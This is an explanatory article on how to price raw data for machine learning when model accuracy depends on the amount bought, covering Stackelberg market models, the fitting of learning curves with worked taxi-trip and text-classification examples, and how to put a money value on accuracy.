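# Pricing raw data for machine learning when accuracy depends on how much data is bought

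## Who buys and sells raw data, and what they have to decide

Data pricing for machine learning is the study of what a seller should charge for raw records and how many the buyer should take. Raw records are data that nobody has built anything from yet, such as GPS traces, photographs, sensor readings and labelled sentences. A machine learning model is a program that finds patterns in these records and uses them to predict new cases. Firms pay for data because a model usually predicts better when it has more records to learn from, but the improvement slows as records accumulate. The first thousand may turn a useless model into a passable one, while another thousand on top of a million changes almost nothing. A record's value therefore depends on how many the buyer already has, so the price and the quantity have to be calculated together.

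### A taxi service as a small data market

Jiao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Profit Maximization Auction and Data Management in Big Data Markets*, studied this problem for a service that predicts how long a taxi trip will take. They started with 1,710,671 recorded trips by 442 drivers, with GPS positions and a timestamp for each trip. After removing faulty records, they trained a random forest (a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees) on 1,160,815 trips and tested it on another 501,858.

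The market has three parties. A data collector gathers and stores trip records from taxis and sells them to a service provider, which uses them to train a model. Taxi drivers pay the provider a fee for predicted times but don't receive the trip records. These records are training data because one purchase serves every later prediction. If the provider also had to buy new inputs for each prediction, such as current traffic readings, those would be prediction data, and the calculations would be different.

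The taxi trips and the model's errors are real, but the market is hypothetical. Jiao and colleagues assume 10,000 potential customers and how much they would pay, then try a range of prices for the data. The example shows how the decisions depend on one another, but not what taxi data sells for.

The parties have other names elsewhere, such as "data source" or "data vendor" for the collector. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Data Markets* that one organisation can sell data in one deal and buy it in the next, and that data brokers do both as their business.

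### Who moves first

The collector first sets a price per data unit, which can be a single record or a fixed portion of the dataset. *Optimal Pricing of Internet of Things* (Abu Alsheikh, Hoang and colleagues, 2020) uses one percent of the full dataset as the unit. Jiao and colleagues likewise measure data size on a scale from 0 to 100, so one unit of taxi data is roughly 11,600 trips.

The provider sees the unit price and decides how many units to buy and what fee to charge customers. It must decide both together, because a more accurate service supports a higher fee, and the fee determines how much revenue the provider gains from extra accuracy.

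Each customer then decides whether to subscribe. Under the rule Abu Alsheikh and colleagues use, a customer subscribes if the fee is no more than what they would pay for a perfect service multiplied by the accuracy of the actual one. A driver who would pay 10 a month for flawless predictions will pay up to 5 for predictions that are right half the time.

Economists call this kind of sequence a Stackelberg game, meaning that one party moves first, another responds, and the first mover foresees the response. Niyato, Abu Alsheikh and colleagues (2016), in *Market Model and Optimal Pricing Scheme of Big Data*, set up the data market this way, with the collector as leader and the provider as follower. The way to solve it is to start from the end:

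1. For any accuracy and any fee, work out how many customers subscribe.
2. For any unit price, find the data size and the fee that leave the provider with the most profit.
3. Treat the data size from step 2 as the collector's demand curve, and pick the unit price at which price times quantity is largest.

For step 3, the collector has to know how accurate the provider's model gets at every data size, how many customers there are and what they would pay. The provider has good reason to keep this information private. Zhang and colleagues point out that this whole family of models assumes complete information, which may not be available in real data markets. Jiao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by taking the unit price as given and solving only the provider's side of the problem.

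Abu Alsheikh and colleagues use the notation most worth knowing. The letter $q$ means accuracy in some of the original papers and quantity in others.

| Quantity | Common symbol | Niyato and colleagues | Jiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data size, in data units | $n$ | $n$ | $q$ |
| Unit price of data | $c$ | $p_b$ | $k$ |
| Accuracy reached with that data size | $q(n)$ | $\phi(n)$ | $r(q)$ |
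| Number of potential customers | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
| Fee per customer | $p_s$ | $p_s$ | $p$ |

The value of accuracy, $V$, is the revenue the provider would gain by raising accuracy from 0 to 1. The provider earns $V \times q(n)$ and pays $c \times n$ for data, and its profit is the difference. In the taxi example, with 10,000 customers and the most profitable fee, $V$ is 2,500 (the paper names no currency).

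### What one more unit is worth

The learning curve $q(n)$ is the accuracy a model reaches when trained on $n$ units of data. For the taxi service, accuracy is the share of predictions within three minutes of the true trip time. Jiao and colleagues trained the model on different amounts of data and fitted a curve to the results. On that curve, accuracy is about 49.4 percent with one unit of data, 51.3 percent with ten and 53.1 percent with all hundred.

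These figures show diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit raises accuracy by less than the one before. Going from one unit to ten adds 1.8 percentage points, and adding another 1.8 points takes ninety more units.

The marginal value of data is the revenue the next unit adds, which equals $V$ times the slope of the learning curve. In the taxi example, it is about 2.0 around the tenth unit and about 0.2 around the hundredth. If the collector charges 0.5 per unit, the provider should buy the tenth unit but not the hundredth. It should stop buying when the marginal value falls to the price, somewhere between those two points.

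The provider must also decide whether to buy at all, which depends on its outside option, meaning what it earns if it buys nothing from this collector. Jiao and colleagues set this at zero, assuming that the provider can offer no service without the data, so it buys only if the best available profit is positive. This assumption favors the collector. By the fitted curve, if it holds for amounts that small, the first unit alone supports revenue of about 1,236, and the other ninety-nine together add about 91. A provider that already owned 11,600 comparable trips would therefore pay at most 91 for the rest of the dataset, while a provider starting from nothing might pay more than 1,300 for all of it.

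*Selling Training Data* (Huang, Zhao and Zhong, 2024) centers on a buyer that already has a model trained on its own data and will keep using it if the deal falls through. In the paper's worked example, an AI company has a filter for harmful content that is right 70 percent of the time. No dataset can improve it by more than 30 percentage points, and if the company values a correct answer at 1, the seller charges 0.30 for a perfect dataset. The seller has to set prices without knowing how good each buyer's existing model is.

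### In what sense quality depends on size

Papers in this field often say that quality depends on the size of the data. Quality here means the accuracy of the model trained on the data, not the accuracy of the records. Abu Alsheikh and colleagues, for example, define service quality as a mapping from the amount of data bought to the accuracy that results. Adding records to a dataset does not correct the errors already in it.

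Accuracy can be treated as a function of dataset size alone when all the records come from one source and are about equally informative, but not when a buyer is comparing sources. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, model the buyer's error as depending on both the number of records and how noisy each one is. In the standard case, the error is proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of records. A buyer therefore needs twice as many records from a source with twice the variance to reach the same error, so a source with a lower price per record can easily cost more for the same accuracy.

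The pricing models assume that accuracy always rises with more data and that each addition helps no more than the last. These assumptions can fail even when all the data comes from a single source. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, includes cases of "peaking", where the error rate falls, rises as more data is added, and then falls again. A provider at a point where the error rate is rising would be paying for data that makes its model worse.

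### Why data is an unusual thing to buy

Collecting data costs money for installing sensors and, as Abu Alsheikh and colleagues add, for the human work of labelling, checking and filling in missing values. Copying the data afterwards costs almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues note that this can ruin sellers under ordinary competition, which pushes prices down towards the cost of one more copy and leaves nothing to pay for the collection.

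Cost is a poor guide to the price of raw data. *DaDaDa* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews the usual valuation methods and finds that cost fails because copying data is nearly free, while income forecasts fail because the same dataset can earn very different amounts for different buyers. That leaves comparison with similar products, which the paper's dataset of marketplace listings is meant to make easier. The three-party model instead derives the price from how the data affects the buyer's accuracy, so Niyato and colleagues write the collector's profit as price times quantity, with no cost term. This is reasonable for trips already recorded, but it omits the largest expense when the collector still has to record them.

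Data is non-rival, meaning that many buyers can use it at once without using it up. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2019) contrasts a kilogram of rice, which is gone once somebody eats it, with the driving records of 10,000 cars, which any number of firms can train on. Selling to one provider therefore leaves the collector with just as much data to sell to the next. A provider may still care who else buys, since a rival service trained on the same trips competes for the same drivers. The owner can encrypt the data or refuse access, but *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2025) calls data only partially excludable, because copies are so easy to make once it is out.

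The last peculiarity of data is that buyers have great trouble judging it before they use it. A used-car buyer can return the car after a test drive, but a data buyer who has examined the whole dataset already has a copy of it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025), a study of data law that models sales of hospital data, traces the idea to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962.

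 In practice, as *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) also records, buyers ask for a sample extract before they sign.

In the pricing model, the provider needs the learning curve to decide how much data to buy, but needs the data to measure the learning curve. Abu Alsheikh and colleagues suggest that a broker could run the measurements for a fee before the data changes hands. In Hu and colleagues' scheme, the seller states the data's quality, the delivered records are tested statistically, and the contract is void if the claim fails the test. The simplest models leave out both remedies and their costs.

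### Ways of charging

Niyato and colleagues list four schemes for selling data on demand:

- per request, where the buyer pays for each query it sends;
- by volume, where the buyer pays for the amount of data transferred;
- by type of data, where different kinds of data carry different rates;
- by corporate subscription, where a company pays for continuing access.

They work out only volume pricing and leave the rest for later. Volume pricing is the natural starting case because the buyer decides directly whether to buy one more unit. A flat price for a whole dataset is then the special case in which the buyer can only buy all of the data or none.

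Some sellers price data by volume. *Equilibrium Pricing in Oligopolistic Data Markets* (Ray Chaudhury, Garg and colleagues, 2026) cites the Snowflake Marketplace, where sellers can charge per query or per row, and the data vendor Bright Data, which charges per thousand records. But most sellers use other schemes. Sun and colleagues collected 16,147 listings from nine marketplaces and found 6,706 free products, 4,510 with a negotiable price, 2,854 subscriptions and 1,450 one-off purchases. Only 627, about 4 percent of the total, charged by usage, which includes both the volume of data downloaded and the number of requests. The amounts sellers charge also vary widely.

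### Where the model came from

The three-party model grew out of research on the "internet of things", meaning networks of sensors and other connected devices. In the mid-2010s, engineers expected these networks to produce more data than people knew how to sell. *Smart Data Pricing Models for Internet-of-Things (IoT)* (2015) proposed a scheme for buying sensor data and selling the resulting services in bundles. Niyato and colleagues published the version described above in 2016. One of their examples was Placemeter, a company that bought street video from people with cameras and sold information about traffic and crowds.

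Their evidence for diminishing returns came from models trained to recognize activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, using data from smartphones that 30 volunteers wore at the waist. Accuracy rose with more data and then flattened for both learning methods they plotted. They put the fitted curve into a simulated market of 500 users and found a unit price that maximized the collector's profit. The next year, Jiao and colleagues replaced the posted customer fee with an auction and added the taxi data. Abu Alsheikh and colleagues added customer surveys on willingness to pay and, in 2020, returned to bundling.

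All of these papers have one collector facing one provider, or several providers who cooperate. This was typical of earlier work. In *Data Pricing in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Cong, Luo and colleagues (2021) found that most studies of data pricing assume, explicitly or implicitly, a single seller or a single buyer with no competition. The 2026 papers mostly relax this assumption and that of complete information. Hu and colleagues have sellers bid against one another when the buyer cannot see their costs or data quality. Ray Chaudhury and colleagues have several sellers post per-record prices to buyers with limited budgets. They construct a two-seller market in which no pair of prices is stable, because one of the sellers can always earn more by changing its price.

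## Measuring how accuracy grows with the amount of data

The next unit of data earns the provider $V$ times the slope of the learning curve, so any error in the slope causes an error in what it pays. One trained model gives only one point on the curve, so the provider has to train the same model on several amounts of data and fit a curve to the accuracies. The fitted curve is less reliable beyond the largest amount tested, and the purchase usually falls there because a provider normally tests on less data than it means to buy.

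### Running the measurement

Most studies follow roughly the same routine.

1. Set aside test records that no model trains on and that resemble the cases customers will bring. Score every model on these same records.
2. Pick training sizes that rise by a constant factor. Mohr and van Rijn (2021), in *Fast and Informative Model Selection using Learning Curve Cross-Validation*, train on 64, 128, 256 and 512 records and so on. Doubling is cheap: if training time is proportional to size, all the smaller runs together cost less than the largest one.
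3. At each size, train the model several times on different random draws and average the scores.
4. Fit a curve by least squares, which means choosing the parameters that make the sum of the squared gaps between measured and fitted accuracy as small as possible.
5. Extend the curve to the size under consideration, with an error range.

For step 3, *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), which uses population registers to predict who will have a child, took 30 random draws at each sample size except two and three million records, where it took one. A single draw is reasonable at those sizes because chance matters most when samples are small.

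Measuring small gains in accuracy takes a large test set. On the taxi curve from Jiao and colleagues, going from 50 units to 100 adds about 0.55 percentage points. With their 501,858 test trips, the standard error of a measured accuracy is about 0.07 points, so a gain of that size is detectable. With 5,000 test trips, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the gain could not be distinguished from chance.

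The curve also depends on two smaller choices, the accuracy measure and how the provider prepares the data. Jiao and colleagues plotted the share of predictions within one, three and five minutes of the true trip time and got a different curve for each, so a provider should use whichever measure its customers would pay for. When preparing data, many pipelines fill in missing values using averages over the whole dataset. *LCDB 1.1* has one version that does this and another that computes such figures from the training subset alone. Only the second suits the question of how much data to get, because a buyer doesn't yet have the rest of the dataset to average over.

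### Four formulas for the curve

The pricing literature and the older work on sample sizes mostly draw on four families of curve.

| Family | Accuracy $q(n)$ | Slope | Ceiling | Value at $n=0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | $1-\dfrac{k}{1+gn}$ | $\dfrac{kg}{(1+gn)^2}$ | 1 | $1-k$ |
| Exponential | $a_1-a_2e^{-a_3n}$ | $a_2a_3e^{-a_3n}$ | $a_1$ | $a_1-a_2$ |
| Logarithmic | $a+b\ln n$ | $b/n$ | none | minus infinity |
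| Inverse power law | $Z-An^{-B}$ | $ABn^{-B-1}$ | $Z$ | minus infinity |

All four rise and flatten, and over a short range they can look almost identical. They differ in how fast the remaining improvement runs out. Under the exponential form, every additional unit removes the same fraction of the gap to the ceiling. Under the power law it takes a doubling of the data to do that, so the gains last much longer. The fraction form behaves like a power law with $B=1$ once $n$ is large, and its ceiling is always perfect accuracy, which is a strong thing to assume about any real service. The logarithmic form adds the same amount with each doubling for ever, and so must eventually pass 100 percent. (For the taxi curve this would take about $10^{28}$ units, so it does no harm in practice.)

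### A fit by hand

As an invented example, suppose a provider trains a model on 100, 200, 400 and 800 records and measures accuracies of 60, 66, 70 and 72.7 percent. Let $n$ be the number of records in hundreds, so $n$ is 1, 2, 4 and 8.

The logarithmic curve is the easiest to fit because it is a straight line in $\ln n$. Let $x$ be the number of doublings, so $x$ is 0, 1, 2 and 3, with mean 1.5. The mean accuracy is 67.175. Least squares gives the slope as the sum of $(x-1.5)(y-67.175)$ divided by the sum of $(x-1.5)^2$:

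$$\frac{21.05}{5}=4.21 \text{ points per doubling.}$$

The line starts at $67.175-1.5\times4.21=60.9$. Dividing 4.21 by $\ln 2$ converts doublings into natural logarithms, and the curve is $q(n)=0.609+0.061\ln n$.

This curve is within a point of every measurement, but it is consistently too high at both ends and too low in the middle. Accuracy rose by 6, 4 and 2.7 points over the three doublings, each gain about two thirds of the one before, whereas a logarithmic curve rises by the same amount at each doubling. A power law multiplies the gap between accuracy and its ceiling by $2^{-B}$ at each doubling, so the gains shrink by the same factor. Setting $2^{-B}=2/3$ gives $B=0.585$. Gains that start at 6 points and shrink by a third each time add up to 18, so the ceiling is $60+18=78$ percent. The resulting curve, $q(n)=0.78-0.18\,n^{-0.585}$, passes through all four points.

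At 6,400 records, the logarithmic curve predicts 86 percent accuracy and the power law 76 percent. The curves already differ at 800 records, where the next hundred would add 0.76 points under the logarithmic curve and 0.39 under the power law. A provider using the logarithmic curve would estimate the marginal value of data at nearly twice what the better-fitting power law supports.

### The published fits

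The power law is the oldest of the four in this kind of work. *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers*, a 2010 paper on diagnosing disease from proteins, fitted an error rate of $0.02+1.052\,N^{-0.597}$ for $N$ training samples. Solving $1.052\,N^{-0.597}=0.08$ gives 75 samples for 10 percent error. Reaching 5 percent would take about 390, and no number of samples would bring the error below 2 percent. A second fit, to a measure that averages over all decision thresholds, reached the same 10 percent with 65 samples.

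Researchers who later studied data markets preferred other forms. For their phone study, Niyato and colleagues cut the recordings into 2.56-second windows, each with 561 measured features, and trained two standard classifiers, a support vector machine and logistic regression, to distinguish six activities. The fraction form fitted the accuracy of both classifiers better than the exponential did. They still favored the exponential for setting prices because its equations were easier to solve, and they warned that a different form might fit other data best.

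| Service and model | Fitted accuracy | At $n=0$ | By guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone activity, support vector machine | $1-1.109/(1+0.271n)$ | −0.11 | about 0.17 |
| Same, exponential form | $1-0.457e^{-0.039n}$ | 0.54 | about 0.17 |
| Phone activity, logistic regression | $1-0.273/(1+0.044n)$ | 0.73 | about 0.17 |
| Same, exponential form | $1-0.21e^{-0.017n}$ | 0.79 | about 0.17 |
| Taxi trips, random forest | $0.4944+0.0079\ln n$ | minus infinity | not applicable |
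| 20 Newsgroups, deep learning | $0.884-0.59e^{-0.114n}$ | 0.29 | about 0.05 |
| Sentiment140, deep learning | $0.82-0.069e^{-0.142n}$ | 0.75 | about 0.50 |

Choosing the form with easier equations can distort the estimated value of additional data. For the support vector machine at $n=50$, the two forms give similar accuracies, 92.4 and 93.5 percent, but their slopes are 0.0014 and 0.0025. The next unit of data is therefore worth 1.8 times as much under the form with the worse fit.

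Abu Alsheikh and colleagues extended the exponential form by letting its ceiling vary. Their text service sorts messages from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of 18,828 online posts, into 20 topics, and one unit is 188 posts. Each unit closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap between the model's accuracy and its ceiling, so about six units, or 1,100 posts, halve the gap. The fit gives 70 percent accuracy at ten units, 82 at twenty and 88 at forty, with almost no gain after that.

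At zero units the same formula gives 29.4 percent accuracy, although a model with no data can only guess among 20 topics and would be right about 5 percent of the time. The formula was fitted to models trained on real subsets of the data, none of them empty, so its value at zero is an extrapolation. By the formula, the first unit raises accuracy by 6 points. If the formula is right at one unit and accuracy at zero is 5 percent, the true gain is about 31 points. For a provider that starts with no data, this error can change the decision on whether to buy any.

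The Sentiment140 curve, for sorting tweets into positive and negative, has a related problem. It begins at 75 percent and rises only 7 points, which probably understates how useful tweets are as training data. One unit is 10,482 tweets, so most of the learning had probably happened before the first measurement, and the curve doesn't show what accuracy a buyer would get from 500 tweets. A provider that cares about small purchases has to measure at small sizes. The taxi curve has the same gap, since a literal reading would give a model trained on a single trip 42 percent accuracy. Niyato and colleagues do at least restrict the fraction form to sizes where it isn't negative, which for the support vector machine means $n$ above 0.4.

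### Which shape to expect

Theory gives some reason to distrust the exponential. The review *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) notes that classical learning theory leads to a power law with an exponent of one half. Exponential curves occur only under strong conditions, such as classes separated by a clear margin or training examples chosen for their usefulness.

The review also covers one explanation for the two shapes, which treats a task as $K$ separate skills, each learned from its first example. If all the skills are equally common, a given skill is still missing after $D$ examples with probability of about $e^{-D/K}$, so the error falls exponentially. If instead a few skills are very common and most are rare, with the frequency of the $k$th skill proportional to $k^{-(1+\beta)}$, then after $D$ examples the model has learned roughly the $D^{1/(1+\beta)}$ most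 common skills. The remaining skills make up a share of the task proportional to $D^{-\beta/(1+\beta)}$, so the error falls as a power law, and extra data stays useful because many rare skills are still unlearned.

Researchers explaining how large language models improve with scale independently reached the same result by assuming that a network learns "quanta" of skill in order of how often they occur in its training text. The result also fits measurements. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021) cites studies that found power laws in machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. For someone selling text to a language model developer, the value of each additional batch should therefore fall slowly, and text on rare subjects should hold its value longest.

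The curve is much harder to measure for a large language model than for taxi trips. The model's performance depends on the number of parameters and the computing budget as well as on the data, so a curve in data alone is meaningful only if the other two stay fixed. A developer also can't afford 30 full-size training runs at each data size. *LCDB 1.1* notes that research on scaling laws covers far larger training sets with far fewer points per curve, and one common shortcut is to fit the power law on small models and small datasets and extrapolate from there. The slope a language model developer relies on when buying data is therefore measured less directly than the slope for any service in the table above.

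Practice for smaller models is still mixed in 2026. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), a counterpart to the phone study that classifies readings from motion sensors, fits logarithmic curves to accuracies at ten sample sizes. It also sets in advance how close a curve must come to count as acceptable. It is good for buyers and sellers to set such a rule before seeing results too, since each side would otherwise be tempted to choose the formula that favors it.

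### How far a pilot can be trusted

*How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) tested the whole routine on image tasks. It fitted four functions (a power law, a logarithm and two other saturating curves) to a small starting dataset and used each to estimate how much data a target accuracy would require. Even small errors in the fitted curve could lead to large over- or underestimates of that amount.

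Where the accuracy curve is flat, a small error in predicted accuracy produces a large error in the estimated amount of data needed to reach a given accuracy. On the taxi curve, a one-point error in accuracy changes that estimate by a factor of $e^{0.01/0.0079}$, or about 3.5. A buyer could predict accuracy to within a point and still order more than three times as many trips as needed.

This also explains why older work looks more reassuring. *Predicting sample size required for classification performance* (2012) fitted power laws that gave more weight to the larger sample sizes, and with no more than 200 samples most of the fitted curves came within about 0.01 of the measured performance. The curves predicted accuracy well, but the amount of data they imply is needed to reach a given accuracy isn't necessarily as reliable. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*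 (2026), a review of methods for medical studies, reports that extrapolation from pilot data varies in accuracy and works better when researchers add similar data from elsewhere to the pilot.

Very small pilot samples give the least reliable predictions. In *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023) fitted power laws to the accuracy of models trained on one to five images per class, then compared the predictions with the accuracy of models trained on up to the full dataset. The predictions were off by an average of 9.2 points across 16 image classification datasets, with errors ranging from 1 point on one set of flower photographs to 26 on a set of car models. In one illustrative case, the power law overestimated the data needed by a factor of twelve.

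A power law is a straight line when both error and data size are on logarithmic scales. Jain and colleagues found that with only a few examples per class, the real curve bends before it straightens, so a straight line fitted to the bent part extrapolates poorly. They instead fit a curve that is quadratic up to some size and straight after it, and they predict the switching point from the learning curves of other datasets. This lowered the average estimation error to 5.8 points, although the plain power law still did better on four of the 16 datasets. Biologists developing *scClassify*, a tool for identifying cell types, had already found in 2020 that one power law fitted poorly at small sizes, and they split it in two. In Tae and Whang's experience, tens of examples are enough to get past the bent part, which is a useful lower limit for a pilot, though the total can still be large in a task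 with many classes.

An error range helps only if it covers the right uncertainty. Mohr and van Rijn (2022), in *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning*, distinguish the noise in each measured point, which comes from random splits and random training, from uncertainty about the fitted curve. More repeats average out the noise. To estimate the uncertainty about the curve, Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022) use bootstrapping in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a follow-up to *How Much More Data Do I Need?*. They draw new sets of points at random from the measured ones, refit the curve to each set and calculate the data requirement each time, which gives a distribution of requirements. A buyer who makes a single purchase and accepts a 5 percent risk of falling short buys the amount that is sufficient under 95 percent of the fits. In their experiments,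 planning with the distribution roughly halved the chance of missing the target compared with planning on a single estimate.

However, refitting the same formula cannot show that the formula is wrong. In the hand-worked example, every resampled logarithmic curve would miss the ceiling at 78 percent. A simple check is to fit the curve without the largest measured size and see how well it predicts the accuracy there. If two families of curves both pass this check but disagree at the size the buyer wants, the gap between their predictions is a more realistic error range than either family gives alone.

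Buying in stages is the most dependable protection against a wrong estimate of how much data is needed. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* inflates each estimate by a correction factor tuned on earlier tasks and allows several rounds of collection, refitting the curve after each. Jain and colleagues also cap each round at the size where their prediction becomes too uncertain. In the case where the power law overstated the data needed by 12 times, their curve overstated it by 1.9 times in one step and 1.2 times in two. Buyers can't buy in stages if the seller offers only the whole dataset.

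### Curves that dip or flatten

Accuracy never falls as data is added in any of the four families, but it does in some real curves. *LCDB 1.1* trained standard models on 72 carefully chosen tabular datasets, with 25 repeats at each size, and tested statistically whether each curve kept improving and kept flattening. About 14 percent of the curves failed at least one test. In 7 percent the error fell and then rose without recovering ("dipping"), and in 4 percent it rose to a temporary peak. The test is cautious but could still produce false alarms in up to 5 percent of cases, so the smaller figures are less certain.

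The risk depends heavily on the model. The problem occurred in 3 percent of cases for random forests, which Jiao and colleagues used for taxi trips. For the two classifiers in the phone study, it occurred in 5 percent of cases for logistic regression and 16 percent for a support vector machine of the same type. The rate was 28 percent for basic neural networks, though standardizing the inputs mostly fixed the problem. It was 38 percent for linear discriminant analysis, whose error peaks when the number of training records is about equal to the number of features. The phone data has 561 features, so a buyer using this method should expect the peak at around 561 records. All these models ran with default settings, and *LCDB 1.1* leaves open whether tuning would remove the problem.

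A power law fits poorly when accuracy does not improve steadily with more data. The typical squared error was more than ten times larger on these curves than on steadily improving ones. A buyer who sees a dip in the pilot should first repeat the runs at that data size and, if the dip remains, try another model before concluding that the data is at fault.

Flat curves are easier to recognize, and they usually mean that more data isn't worth buying. In an extreme case from Mohr and van Rijn's 2021 paper, a linear classifier on a dataset called NUMERAI28.6 was wrong 48 percent of the time with both 4,000 and 90,000 training records. *SPARC* (2026), a system for predicting the properties of materials, uses the fitted slope to distinguish flat curves from rising ones. On 99 records about hydrogen-producing polymers, the curve predicts that ten more records would raise $R^2$ (the share of variation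 the model explains) by 0.0079. On 160 records about the stability of oxygen-producing catalysts, the predicted gain is 0.00007, less than a hundredth as much. These are extrapolations from tiny datasets, and nobody has checked them against new records, but the difference is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a good deal.

A plateau is specific to the model and the data, however. In *SeaAlert* (2026), a system that grades the severity of distress calls at sea, two models stopped improving much after about half the training data. The simpler one levelled off at a score of about 0.70 and a neural language model at 0.73 to 0.74. The ranking of models can also change as the data grows. Mohr and van Rijn mention a dataset of phishing websites on which one tree-based method was the worst of those tried with 1,000 or fewer records and the best with 10,000. A buyer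 who picks a model using a small sample, then measures the curve for that model alone, could choose the wrong model and misjudge how much accuracy would improve with more data.

### When a record counts for less than one

All these curves assume that each new record is as informative as the last. But the number of records on the seller's invoice (the nominal size) can be well above the number that improve the model (the useful size).

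Some of the loss shows up on inspection. Jiao and colleagues discarded about 48,000 taxi trips, or 3 percent, in cleaning, and a buyer paying by the raw trip would have paid for those too. Missing labels can make far more of the data unusable. The survey in the births study had 987 usable training cases, which the team raised to 1,688 by using registers to look up the outcomes of respondents whose answers were missing. A buyer without access to the registers would have paid for all 1,688 cases but trained on only 987.

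The buyer also sets aside some records for testing. The 20 Newsgroups experiment used 13,180 of the 18,828 posts for training and the rest for testing, so someone who bought all 100 units would train on 70.

An exact copy of a record adds no new information for most models, so a dataset in which a fifth of the records are copies behaves roughly like one four fifths the size. Copies do more damage when they land in both the training and the test data, because the model can then score well by memorizing answers, which makes the measured accuracy curve too high. Duplicates therefore have to be removed before the data is split into training and test sets.

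Overlap with data the provider already holds works in a similar way. If it holds $n_0$ units, buys $n$ more and a share $s$ of these are records it already has, the gain in accuracy is

$$q\big(n_0+(1-s)n\big)-q(n_0).$$

On the 20 Newsgroups curve, a buyer who already has ten units and buys ten more gains 12.8 points of accuracy if all ten are new, and 8.2 points if half are repeats. The repeats add nothing, but the gain falls by only about a third because the last five new units would have added less than the first five. A fair discount for overlap is therefore smaller than the share of repeated records, at least on a curve that flattens this quickly.

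Noise has a similar effect. Under the rule from Hu and colleagues, doubling the noise variance halves a source's useful size. The rule only covers noise that averages out, whereas label errors that consistently go in one direction do not cancel with more data. Tae and Whang warn that noisy or biased records can make a model worse.

*Slice Tuner* mainly addresses purchases of records of a kind the buyer already has plenty of. Its example is an online app store with many American customers and few from elsewhere. More American records would barely improve the store's recommendations for Americans and could bias the model against everyone else. The method therefore fits a separate learning curve for each group, or slice, and spends the budget where the curves are still steep. Because records about one group can also change the model's accuracy on another, it remeasures the curves as new data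 arrives. A provider can do a rough version of this by hand, and may well find that 5,000 records from one region are worth more than 50,000 from another.

### Who runs the test before a sale

A buyer can run the whole procedure on a sample if the sample is drawn at random from the data the seller will deliver. Sellers have an incentive to send their cleanest records, and a sample from one city or one month is a poor guide to the rest. Letting the buyer choose which record numbers to receive is safer. The sample must also be large enough to provide subsets of at least four sizes, because a three-parameter curve can pass through almost any three points, leaving none to check the fit.

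A provider that already has data should test the sample by adding it in steps to its own records, rather than starting from zero. This measures the slope of the accuracy curve at the amount of data it already has, and reflects overlap and differences in quality between the two datasets.

The sample approach has a drawback for the seller, because a small free sample can give the buyer much of the accuracy that the full dataset supports. On the 20 Newsgroups curve, five units out of a hundred bring accuracy to 55 percent, which is 62 percent of what the full dataset can achieve. On the taxi curve, one percent of the trips provides 93 percent of the full dataset's accuracy.

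The paid broker that Abu Alsheikh and colleagues suggest would avoid this, though they say little about how it would work in practice. The broker would presumably need the seller's full dataset, the buyer's training code and, ideally, the buyer's own test records, since a score on the seller's test data shows how well the model does on the seller's kind of case. It would send back only a list of dataset sizes and accuracies, so the buyer would learn the curve without seeing any records. The buyer would also have little to extrapolate, because the broker can train on all the data. Both sides would have to trust the broker with what they would not show each other, and the fee would have to be smaller than the loss from the mistake it prevents. With the taxi data, the ninety-nine units after the first add about 91 to revenue in total, which leaves very little room for a fee.

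## Putting a money value on accuracy

A learning curve gives accuracy in percentage points, but the collector charges money. To compare accuracy with the price of the data, the provider needs $V$, the money value of accuracy. For a subscription service, $V$ depends on how many potential customers there are and what they would pay.

### A service sold by subscription

Let $\theta$ be the most a customer would pay for a perfect service. Abu Alsheikh and colleagues assume that $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value in that range is equally common among the $M$ potential customers. They also assume that willingness to pay is proportional to accuracy $q$, so a customer will pay at most $\theta q$.

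1. At a fee $p_s$, a customer subscribes if $\theta q \ge p_s$. The share of customers who do so is $1-p_s/q$.
2. Revenue is therefore $M p_s(1-p_s/q)$.
3. A higher fee brings in more from each subscriber but drives some away. The two effects balance where $M(1-2p_s/q)=0$, which gives $p_s=q/2$.
4. At that fee half the customers subscribe, and revenue is $M\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac q2=Mq/4$.

Revenue is a straight line in $q$, so $V=M/4$. If the keenest customer would pay $W$ instead of 1, $V=MW/4$.

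Abu Alsheikh and colleagues take $M=50$ for their text-sorting service, so $V$ is 12.5. At the data size they choose, accuracy is about 81 percent and the fee is 0.41. The 25 subscribers then bring in about 10.2, of which the service spends 1.9 on data.

If the service were free, all the customers together would value it at $Mq/2$. The provider's revenue, $V$, is only half of that. Subscribers keep a quarter because most of them would have paid more than the fee, and the last quarter is lost because the other customers don't subscribe. A provider that weighs only its own revenue against the price of data will therefore buy less data than would be best for itself and its customers combined.

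The formula also assumes that the provider raises its fee as the service improves. Suppose there are 1,000 potential customers, the most interested would pay at most 10 for a perfectly accurate service, and accuracy rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the provider raises the fee from 2.50 to 4, revenue rises from 1,250 to 2,000, a gain of 750. If it keeps the fee at 2.50, more people subscribe, but revenue reaches only about 1,719, a gain of about 469.

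Abu Alsheikh and colleagues treat the cost of serving each subscriber as negligible. Adding a cost $s$ per subscriber changes the best fee to $(q+s)/2$ and the profit before paying for data to $M(q-s)^2/4q$. With $q=0.8$ and $s=0.2$, that profit is 44 percent lower than with no serving cost, but the extra profit from a small gain in accuracy is only 6 percent lower. Serving costs therefore affect the decision to offer the service much more than the choice of how much data to buy, which they barely change.

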